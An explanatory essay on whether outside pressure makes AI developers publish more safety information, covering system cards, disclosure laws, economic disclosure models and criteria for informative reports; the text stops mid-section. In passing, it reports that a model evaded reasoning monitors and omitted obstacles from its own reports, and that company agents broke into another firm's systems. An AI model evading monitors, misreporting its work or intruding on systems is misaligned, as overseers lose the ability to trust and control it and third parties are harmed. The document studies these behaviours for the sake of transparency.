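# Do outside evaluators, journalists and buyers make AI developers disclose more about safety?

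## What AI developers publish about safety, and who asks them for it

Companies that build large AI models publish safety disclosures, which describe the dangers they tested for, what they found, which safeguards they added, and sometimes what went wrong. Most of this disclosure began voluntarily. Three groups outside the companies press for it: evaluators who test the models or score the companies, journalists who report what is missing, and buyers who want answers before they sign a contract. Developers have often published after these groups asked. It is harder to establish that they published because they were asked, since over the same years they also made promises to governments, legislatures turned some of those promises into law, and developers watched what their rivals published.

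### Four kinds of document

Developers publish a system card, which some companies call a model card, when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, Astra and Sol. It has sections on training data, on OpenAI's internal use of the models, on their capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and on safeguards. It also contains unflattering admissions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) highlighted OpenAI's statements that the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some tests, and that both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

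AI developers have no common format for publishing safety information. Google issued a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety and security report. In thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz welcomed the length but complained that he often could not tell what a score meant, and that Google switched which older model it used for comparison so that the new one always came out ahead. The existence or length of a model card is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader can learn from it.

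A frontier safety framework is a standing policy that a developer writes before any particular release. It names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a current example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, shows such a policy in use. Anthropic judged that the model could help with the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons, which it labels CB-1, but not with novel ones, which it labels CB-2. It released the model with the biological safeguards it had applied to two earlier models.

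Risk reports cover a developer's overall position at a given date and don't have to coincide with a launch. In the same system card, Anthropic repeats its view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low, but refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasons instead of giving them in the card.

The last kind, the incident report, follows an event that the developer did not plan. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident the month before, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Follow-up can come months later and in another form. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November 18 post, that it had since restructured its research systems to cut off models in training from the live internet, and that it now monitors every internal deployment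 in which models use tools.

Safety documents tied to a model's release leave a gap, because developers use powerful models on their own research, sometimes well before the public can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on such models. It proposes that developers disclose, among other things, how long the models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. OpenAI includes a section on internal use in its GPT-6.2 card, but the content of that section is still largely up to the company.

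### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing by internal and external teams, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only the sixth committed the companies to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety tests. None carried a penalty, and nobody set up a mechanism to check whether the companies complied.

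Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and searched for evidence on each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Companies earned points only for material they had published themselves. A zero therefore means that the team found no adequate public proof, though the company may have kept the promise without publishing any. The scores are thus poor evidence of whether companies kept their promises, but rather better evidence of how much they disclosed.

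The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple, the latest to sign, scored 13.3%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Two of the five indicators OpenAI missed were under the public-reporting commitment, where the scorers gave it no credit for reporting limitations or appropriate uses.

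Protection of model weights was the weakest area, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The 17% figure matches the company scores, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two others can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48. Companies can defend withholding some details, because a full account of their security measures would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that, for each indicator, at least one company gave public evidence.

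Wang and colleagues report that 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them had also signed at the White House. The others included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu. The commitments aimed to improve risk management, increase accountability, and make companies sufficiently transparent to outsiders.

In September 2024, Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's AI adviser, said the signatories had kept their promise to publish a model card with each major new system (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). But in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 all launched without one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, concluded in June 2025 that the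 industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency.

### What the law now requires

California was the first American state to legislate on frontier AI. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*.

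The details matter for what follows, because they mark off what developers must publish from what they choose to. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included, carry the heavier duties:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days together with a justification.
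- By the time they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report. It has to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

All developers above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will get an anonymized digest once a year, starting in 2027. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,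 or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers can comply with summaries, and the law encourages better disclosure but does not require it.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 113, these duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine such providers dates from August 2, 2026. Providers can show compliance by following the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Those that follow it must write a model report that describes, among other things, how they use the model to develop and oversee other models. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Charnock and colleagues treat the periodic reports due under all three regimes as private communications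 to regulators. Much of the information the law has added will therefore not reach journalists or customers.

### Who asks, and what they can hold back

Evaluators can refuse a good score or an endorsement, both of which developers evidently value. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing agreed with its own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. Such a statement has value only if the outside tester could have disagreed in public. Evaluators who test a model before release also depend on the developer for access, which gives them less leverage. Those who score companies on published documents, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, don't need the developer's permission.

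Journalists can press AI developers for information through their coverage. For the first anniversary of the White House commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. MLex, a regulatory news service, asked similar questions later that year. Again, every company except Inflection gave details, though Inflection's chief executive sent a general statement. Miller observed that none of the updates contained the word "audit", an omission the companies were unlikely to point out themselves. Companies clearly do answer when asked, but these answers were mostly lists of things they were already doing, and they went to reporters, who chose what to print.

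Buyers have the most direct leverage, since a government department or a bank can decline to sign the contract, but their interests are narrower than the public's. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect record on reporting capabilities to market forces, which is plausible because customers want to know what a product can do. They may not press as hard for information about biological weapons. A buyer who does ask may also receive the answer under a confidentiality agreement, in which case public disclosure does not increase.

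### Why a report after criticism is weak evidence

If a developer publishes a fuller report some weeks after outsiders criticize it for saying too little, the timing alone does not show that the criticism worked. Showing that would require knowing what the developer would have published without the criticism, which nobody observes.

The GPT-6.2 card shows how hard it is to tell whether outside pressure led to a disclosure. The card appeared four months after the Hugging Face incident and contains some frank admissions, but OpenAI had other reasons to publish it. OpenAI had released a long card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so another was to be expected with the next major model. SB 53 required a transparency report in any case, and Google's 217 pages on Gemini 4 Argon offered an obvious comparison the same autumn. Any of these could explain why the card exists. They explain less well some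 of its particular admissions, which the law's requirement for summaries would not obviously have forced, so evidence of outside pressure would have to come from those admissions.

A developer's existing plans to publish are the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because outsiders usually cannot see them. California's legislators recorded in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry practice. The law therefore cannot be credited with starting that practice, and a critic cannot be credited with a disclosure that a company was already about to make. A law can also influence developers before it takes effect. Legislators introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, almost a year before it was in force, and a developer that published more during that year may have been preparing to comply.

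The influence of rivals is even harder to assess because it mixes with outside demand. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers may improve their practices to look "best in class" after a competitor does so first. If rankings and press comparisons create the wish to look good, evaluators and journalists deserve part of the credit for what seems to be competition. Outside scrutiny may also have increased disclosure through legislation. Rishi Bommasani, who helped score the White House signatories, was also a lead writer of the California report, which SB 53's findings cite. A comparison of companies before and after a critical article would miss such an effect.

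With thousands of companies, a researcher could compare those under pressure with similar ones left alone. Ideally there would be a natural experiment, in which an outside event raises the pressure on some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their own plans. There are very few AI firms to compare, and they differ in ways that matter. In the scoring study, the July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but this gap does not show that committing early made companies more open. The early group was made up largely of the leading developers, and both groups had had more than 15 months to publish by the time of scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else, but they too may have been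 more open before they joined. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that readers can tell whether the promise changed anything.

The leading companies are also poor controls for one another. If a newspaper criticizes one developer for a missing card, other developers may publish more to avoid the same treatment. Comparing the target with the others would then understate the article's effect. Disclosure also affects criticism. Mowshowitz could object to Google's choice of comparisons only because Google had published them, so the more open company may attract more detailed criticism.

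The case that outside pressure led a developer to disclose more is stronger when outsiders had named a specific omission, the developer then supplied that item, no law required it, and the developer had given no earlier sign of planning to. The case is stronger still if comparable developers that nobody had challenged left the same item out.

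## What economic theory predicts about disclosure under outside pressure

In the simplest economic models of disclosure, firms publish what they know without outside pressure. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so every firm whose news is better than the worst possible gains by publishing it, a result economists call unraveling. Evaluators and journalists would have little to add if this held for AI developers, so the case for outside pressure depends on why unraveling fails.

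### Why silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. He can print that number on the box, print something vaguer, or leave the box blank. He cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards.

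Suppose an apple seller leaves a box unlabeled. Buyers conclude that it is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have written "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, they read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". Buyers therefore pay for the lowest number consistent with the label, and the seller does best to print the true number.

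Firms of differing quality won't all stay silent, because the best silent firm can always gain by disclosing. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no firm discloses, the audience values each at the average, 50. Every firm above 50 then gains by disclosing. Once those firms disclose, the silent ones average 25, so firms above 25 gain by disclosing too. That lowers the silent average to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing.

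Grossman's result holds even without competition. He studies a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people, and finds that even this seller discloses everything. So the small number of AI developers is not in itself a reason for unraveling to fail.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result in a setting closer to a system card. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He may report or conceal each piece but may not misreport any. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer's equilibrium strategy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that the salesman would withhold only something very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. The detection condition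 is hard to meet for a system card, because a reader would have to know which test results the developer left out and usually has no list to check against.

Unraveling also works only on claims that somebody can verify. Grossman contrasts a doctor who names his medical school and the number of malpractice suits against him with one who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check the second claim, mainly because "best" has no definite meaning. A developer's score on a named test, with the settings stated, resembles the first doctor's facts, while a statement that the company takes safety seriously resembles the second doctor's claim. A skeptical reader should give such a statement about as much weight as no statement at all.

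Under Grossman's assumptions, a law against lying would be enough to make sellers disclose the facts, and a law requiring disclosure would add nothing. Some major AI models launched in 2025 without a system card, which suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails for AI developers.

### Three reasons firms stay silent

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, credit Robert Verrecchia with showing in 1983 that full disclosure may fail when disclosing has drawbacks for the firm. A firm only slightly better than the silent average gains little by revealing itself, so it keeps quiet if the drawbacks outweigh that gain. Its silence raises the average quality of the silent group, which gives the audience less reason to think badly of other firms that say nothing. As a result, firms above some quality threshold disclose and those below it stay silent. For an AI developer, disclosure takes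 staff time, can help rivals or attackers, and can bring unfavorable headlines about whatever the developer admits.

Audiences may also doubt that the firm has the information at all. Ronald Dye introduced this idea in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed it in 1988. A firm with a bad result can then hide among firms that never ran the test. The effect is easy to compute for the same even spread of quality from 0 to 100. Let disclosure be free, let everyone in the audience reason correctly, and let p be the probability that a firm has measured its own quality. A firm that has done so discloses if its quality is above the threshold t that solves

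p·t²/200 + (1 − p)·t = 50·(1 − p)

If the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm has run the test (p = 0.5), the threshold t is about 41, so a firm with a result of 40 loses nothing by withholding it. The threshold falls to 24 at p = 0.9 and to 9 at p = 0.99. Firms can therefore withhold bad results without penalty unless the audience is almost certain that they ran the test.

Lastly, audiences may not infer that silence means bad news, as the argument requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple two-player game. A sender held private information and could choose whether to disclose it, and a receiver acted on what the sender had told them. The experimenters also asked both players for their beliefs, which lets them distinguish a sender who fails to see the advantage of disclosure from one who correctly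 expects to get away with silence.

In a laboratory game, senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many departed from the theory by not being skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Withholding was therefore a sensible response. A model launch is very different from a laboratory game, and some of its readers are specialists, but most readers of safety information have rarely had the chance to learn what developers had previously withheld.

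### An example with numbers

A small model can combine the cost of disclosure with a partly credulous audience. Let x be a firm's safety quality, again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let the audience value the firm at the quality it expects. Disclosure is accurate and costs c, in the same units. A share n of the audience takes silence to mean average quality, 50. The rest understand that only firms below some threshold t stay silent, so they expect a silent firm to have quality t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

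t − c = (1 − n)·t/2 + 50n

The left side is the firm's value if it discloses, and the right side is its value if it does not. Solving for t gives (2c + 100n)/(1 + n). If both c and n are zero, t is zero and the market unravels completely.

With a cost of 10 and half the audience credulous, the threshold t is about 47, so some 53% of firms disclose. Suppose outside scrutiny makes people more suspicious of silence, and the credulous share n falls to 0.2. The threshold drops to about 33, and two-thirds of firms disclose. The firms that start disclosing have qualities between 33 and 47, all below average. One would expect scrutiny to affect these firms, since the better ones were already disclosing.

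The same scrutiny may also raise the cost of disclosing, for instance because reporters who notice missing reports also write up the worst passages of published ones. If the cost rises from 10 to 20, the threshold rises to 50. Only half of firms then disclose, slightly fewer than before the scrutiny began, even though the audience is much harder to fool. On balance, the scrutiny increases disclosure if the new cost is below 18 and reduces it if the cost is above 18.

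Nobody has measured c or n for AI developers, so these figures show only that the effect can go either way. The example also assumes that a firm either reveals its quality exactly or reveals nothing, whereas real developers can publish a long report that omits the most important result.

### When outsiders punish selective disclosure

Lyon and Maxwell study this third choice. They define greenwash as publishing positive information about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the negative, so that the company looks better than it is even though everything it publishes is true. They start from the observation that activists often attack companies that claim to be virtuous more fiercely than companies that claim nothing. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for advertising its investments in renewable energy, while Exxon,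 a vocal climate change skeptic, attracted less attention.

In their model a firm has two activities. Each turns out a success, worth u, with probability r, or a failure, worth the smaller amount d. The public knows r, which works as the firm's reputation. The manager learns the outcome of each activity with probability θ, and can reveal or withhold what he knows but cannot lie. If he reveals a success and leaves the other activity out, an activist investigates. With probability α the activist proves that he was hiding a failure, and the firm suffers a penalty P. The strength of the pressure is the expected penalty divided by the most that the firm could gain from greenwashing:

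η = αP/(u − d)

The pressure affects only a manager who knows of one success and one failure. He can reveal both, reveal only the success, or say nothing. Without a penalty, he always greenwashes, meaning he reveals only the success. Under mild pressure (η below one half), firms with poor reputations reveal both outcomes, those in the middle still greenwash, and those with very good reputations say nothing. Some firms near the boundaries between these groups randomize. Once η reaches 1, no firm greenwashes. Firms with a reputation below r = 1/(2 − θ) reveal both outcomes, and those above it say nothing.

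The table illustrates why the better firm stops disclosing by applying Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two firms, each with one known success and one known failure. It assumes that a success is worth 100, a failure is worth nothing, and managers learn of each outcome 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, the dividing line is a reputation of about 83%.

| What the manager reveals | Firm's value if its reputation is 30% | Firm's value if its reputation is 90% |
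|---|---|---|
| Only the success, no penalty | 108 | 164 |
| Only the success, expected penalty of 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Both outcomes | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 16 | 112 |

Without a penalty, both firms publicize the success. With a penalty, the firm with the poor reputation also discloses the failure, because people already expected failures from it and the success is a valuable surprise. The firm with the good reputation discloses nothing, because people expected it to succeed anyway and readily believe that it has not yet learned its results. Lyon and Maxwell call firms with the poor reputation "informed browns" and those with the good reputation "uninformed greens". They warn that campaigners who want more disclosure should choose their targets carefully, since a threat of exposure can make uninformed greens "clam up".

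Lyon and Maxwell's conclusion depends on which firms the activist punishes. The activist in their model follows a fixed rule of punishing only selective disclosure, so a firm that says nothing is safe. A manager who knows only of failures therefore stays silent however strong the pressure becomes. Silence would be less attractive if outsiders criticized missing reports as well as misleading ones. They chose the rule because it matches how many activists behave, but it fits AI less well because critics have also attacked AI developers for publishing no system card.

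The amount a firm discloses is a poor guide to its record, because a better firm has more successes to report but is also more likely to say nothing when its results are mixed. Ranking AI developers by how much they publish therefore doesn't show which are safer. As θ, the chance that the manager knows his own results, approaches 1, firms with mixed records move to full disclosure, since nobody believes any longer that they don't know. But a manager who foresees this has no reason within the model to pay for better internal measurement, because it would take away his excuse for not disclosing. The equivalent danger in AI is that pressure to publish test results makes developers less willing to run the tests, unless they need the results for their own purposes, as they often do.

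### What each kind of outsider should change

Evaluators mainly remove doubt about whether the information exists. Once readers know that an outside body has tested a model for help with cyberattacks, they can no longer attribute a missing result to a test that nobody ran. The calculation above represented this change by raising the probability that the firm had run the test from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowered the threshold from 41 to 24. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, raising the manager's chance of knowing each outcome from 80% to 90% is just enough to move the firm with the 90% reputation from silence to full disclosure. If evaluators affect AI developers this way, developers should disclose more about the risks that evaluators are known to have tested, and their disclosure on other topics should change little.

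An evaluator who publishes findings independently can also lead a developer to disclose less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study audiences with more than one source of information. They start from the idea that when two people disagree, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view, on average. A firm that stays silent because disclosure is costly knows that it may be better than the audience assumes. If it expects an evaluator to correct the audience's view, it has less reason to disclose.

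In the earlier example, this effect can be large enough to leave the audience worse informed than it would be without an evaluator. Suppose the whole audience is skeptical and disclosure costs 10, so the threshold is 20 and 80% of firms disclose. Then add an evaluator who publishes the true quality of half of all firms. More firms now stay silent because the evaluator may publish their quality anyway, and the threshold rises to 40. Sixty percent disclose and the evaluator reveals half of the rest, so the public again learns the quality of 80%. But the unknown firms now range from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 20, so the audience knows less about their quality. Kartik and colleagues find that an evaluator can leave the audience worse informed more generally when disclosure is the costly choice.

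They also find that the effect reverses, under some conditions, when concealment is costly, because outside information then encourages firms to disclose. If disclosure in the example is free, silence costs 10, and half the audience is credulous, the threshold for disclosure starts at 20 and the same evaluator lowers it to about 7. Whether evaluators lead developers to publish more or replace what developers would have published may therefore depend on whether anyone else imposes a cost on silence.

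Journalists are the obvious candidates for that job. When they report that a model has launched without a system card, readers who would never have looked for one learn that it is missing, which lowers n. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes from research of this kind that policymakers should help customers understand silence, and reporters can do much the same. Journalists also raise c when they turn a developer's admissions into damaging stories. The theory therefore gives no single prediction for press coverage. It suggests that stories about missing reports should increase disclosure, while stories that single out the frankest passages of published reports should make the next ones more guarded. Coverage that attacks selective reporting but ignores silence carries the risk that Lyon and Maxwell describe, and the developer with the best reputation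 for safety would be the most likely to say less. Lyon and Maxwell also predict that pressure can increase disclosure, and they cite field evidence that companies in polluting industries disclosed more in response to shareholder pressure.

Buyers can reward disclosure with business. In the example, suppose that press scrutiny has cut n to 0.2 but raised the cost of disclosure to 20, leaving the threshold at 50. If customers offer business worth 10 to any firm that discloses, the net cost falls back to 10 and the threshold to 33. Large buyers may also be harder to fool than the general public. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not skeptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback, and a procurement office that deals with many suppliers gets more feedback than most readers do.

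The buyer's money improves public disclosure only if the buyer asks for a public answer. If a vendor that fears publicity answers privately, the threshold for everyone else stays at 50.

Buyers may not need safety information from a developer if they can get a warranty instead. Grossman considers products whose quality is too costly to describe or check, such as the construction of a car, but whose failures are easy to observe. The seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, and if it provides less than full cover, buyers conclude that he is trying to mislead them about quality. A bank that buys an AI system could similarly ask the developer to pay for any damage the system causes. The bank would learn something about the risk from whether the developer agreed, even if neither of them published a test result.

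## How to tell an informative safety report from a long one

A bank may learn more from one sentence in which a developer agrees to pay for any damage its model causes than from a safety report of several hundred pages. Volume is how much a developer publishes, measured by the number of documents, pages, topics or indicators met (the Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators). Informativeness is how much a disclosure lets a competent reader revise a belief or a decision about risk.

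Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would give someone real help in making a biological weapon. The developer writes that it found no meaningful increase in risk. Perhaps 95% of developers with harmless models would write that sentence, but so would 90% of those with dangerous ones, because some test badly and "meaningful" is vague. By Bayes' rule, the reader's estimate falls from 20% to 19%.

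Now suppose the developer instead reports that its model scored low on a test where 80% of harmless models score low but only 10% of dangerous ones do. The estimated chance that the model is dangerous falls to 3%. A high score would also be informative, because it would raise the estimate to 53%. Extra sentences don't change the estimate if developers of harmless and dangerous models could write them equally easily.

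In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a lot of text but not much information in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all the models had a card, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. But the safety sections often held only a general disclaimer, such as that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it or when it had failed. Chae and colleagues also found that a model's downloads predicted almost nothing about the number of safety-related keywords in its card, and they concluded that demand does not drive this documentation. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because downloads measure demand for a model, not for information about its safety, and a keyword count measures the volume of safety text, not how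 informative it is.

### Eight things to look for

A reader can judge how informative a safety report is by checking it for eight things, the most basic of which is a specific result. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a bad example from Meta. The company's public account of its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 was one sentence, in which it wrote that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do. Readers could not tell what the model had scored, or even whether its safeguards were on during the tests.

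How a test is run can matter as much as the score. When OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 59%, the same as the older o1, and so looked no more capable. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

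Readers also need to know how hard testers tried to get the best performance out of a model, for instance with better prompts, search tools, repeated attempts or extra training. If testers did little of this work, called elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A score also needs a baseline or a threshold. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved but not how worried they should be. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found Gemini ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test and Gemini took the easier one. A threshold can be used instead of expert scores, preferably one the developer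 set before seeing the model's score.

Results from before and after safeguards measure different things. A pre-mitigation result comes from a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and it approximates what a thief or a determined attacker could get. A post-mitigation result comes from the model with its safeguards on. Bowen and colleagues estimated both for four models, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models rarely refuse, for the first and 39 dangerous open-ended requests for the second. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 55% and 45% of the questions correctly. A reader who saw only the question scores would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o, while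 one who saw only the compliance rates would have grouped it with Gemini. The figures are rough because 39 requests is a small sample and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards.

Unfavorable findings make the rest of a report more credible, because a developer that wanted only to reassure people would have left them out. OpenAI, for example, admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded some monitors better than its predecessor. A report without any such findings is hard to interpret, since the model may have done well or the developer may have omitted them. It is easier to interpret if the developer stated before testing which results would have changed its mind.

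It is difficult to judge evaluators' independence from a mention of "external experts". Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Readers therefore need to know who the evaluators were, who paid them, what access they had, and whether they could have published a bad result.

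A customer deciding whether to adopt a model at launch cannot use a report that comes out two months later. Dates within the report also help readers judge whether the safety team had time to act on its results, since a team that got them the night before release had little chance to do so. Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its surrounding software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

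The last item is coverage of models that the developer uses internally, often before any public release. Readers can check whether the report answers questions that Charnock and colleagues propose, such as what share of the company's internal computing goes to these models, which uses of them the company prohibits, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to fool its monitors.

### Scoring systems and their blind spots

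In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned many of these questions into a scoring system for evidence from benchmarks (fixed sets of questions and tasks) on chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, in six groups: the threat that the test addresses, how its designers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results.

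A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. On statistical uncertainty, for example, the report needs a confidence interval or a similar measure to get half a point, and also the number of test runs to get the full point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

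Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, and none came close to meeting all the criteria. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM and acknowledge that the scoring takes some judgment, though they invited the companies to dispute the scores. The scores are also 18 months old and cover three of the most detailed reports of the time, so they are a poor guide to current reports or to the industry as a whole.

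STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, or studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task. It also scores only the reporting of a test, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if it gave readers enough detail to see the problem.

A simpler standard is to report test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. Few developers did this when Bowen and colleagues reviewed their practice in early 2025. OpenAI's system card for o1 gave both sets of results. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so it has no reason to test the safeguards if the model cannot do serious harm without them. Bowen and colleagues answer that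 the developer will need safeguards for later, more capable models and should find out early whether they work. They concede that their proposal addresses misuse by people and does little about models that deceive their testers.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine how well reports describe the circumstances of a test. They look for who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, who reviewed the work, and what assumptions, justifications and limitations the evaluators stated. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each item, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment.

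Outside evaluators did no better on integrity than developers. Seven of the 20 reports came from Apollo Research, the nonprofit evaluator METR and government AI safety institutes, and all seven scored zero. These evaluators may have been independent, but readers had to take that on trust. Audit Cards also have weaknesses. An evaluator can earn full marks by stating that nobody reviewed its work and justifying the omission, and Staufer and colleagues accept that a card gives no assurance that its contents are true.

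*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves evaluators some work. It gathers published scores, flags missing test settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported each score and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and developers supplied none.

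In Evaluation Cards, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party each. When several organizations had published comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the software's 5% threshold about half the time. A score that only the developer has published is therefore weak evidence, even if the developer is honest. But Evaluation Cards cover AI benchmarks in general, not just safety tests, and the software cannot flag a test that the developer ran and never mentioned.

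### What accounting researchers measure

Researchers who study company reports, unlike most who study AI safety, have thousands of long documents, too many to read closely. They use software to measure features of the text that should correlate with informativeness.

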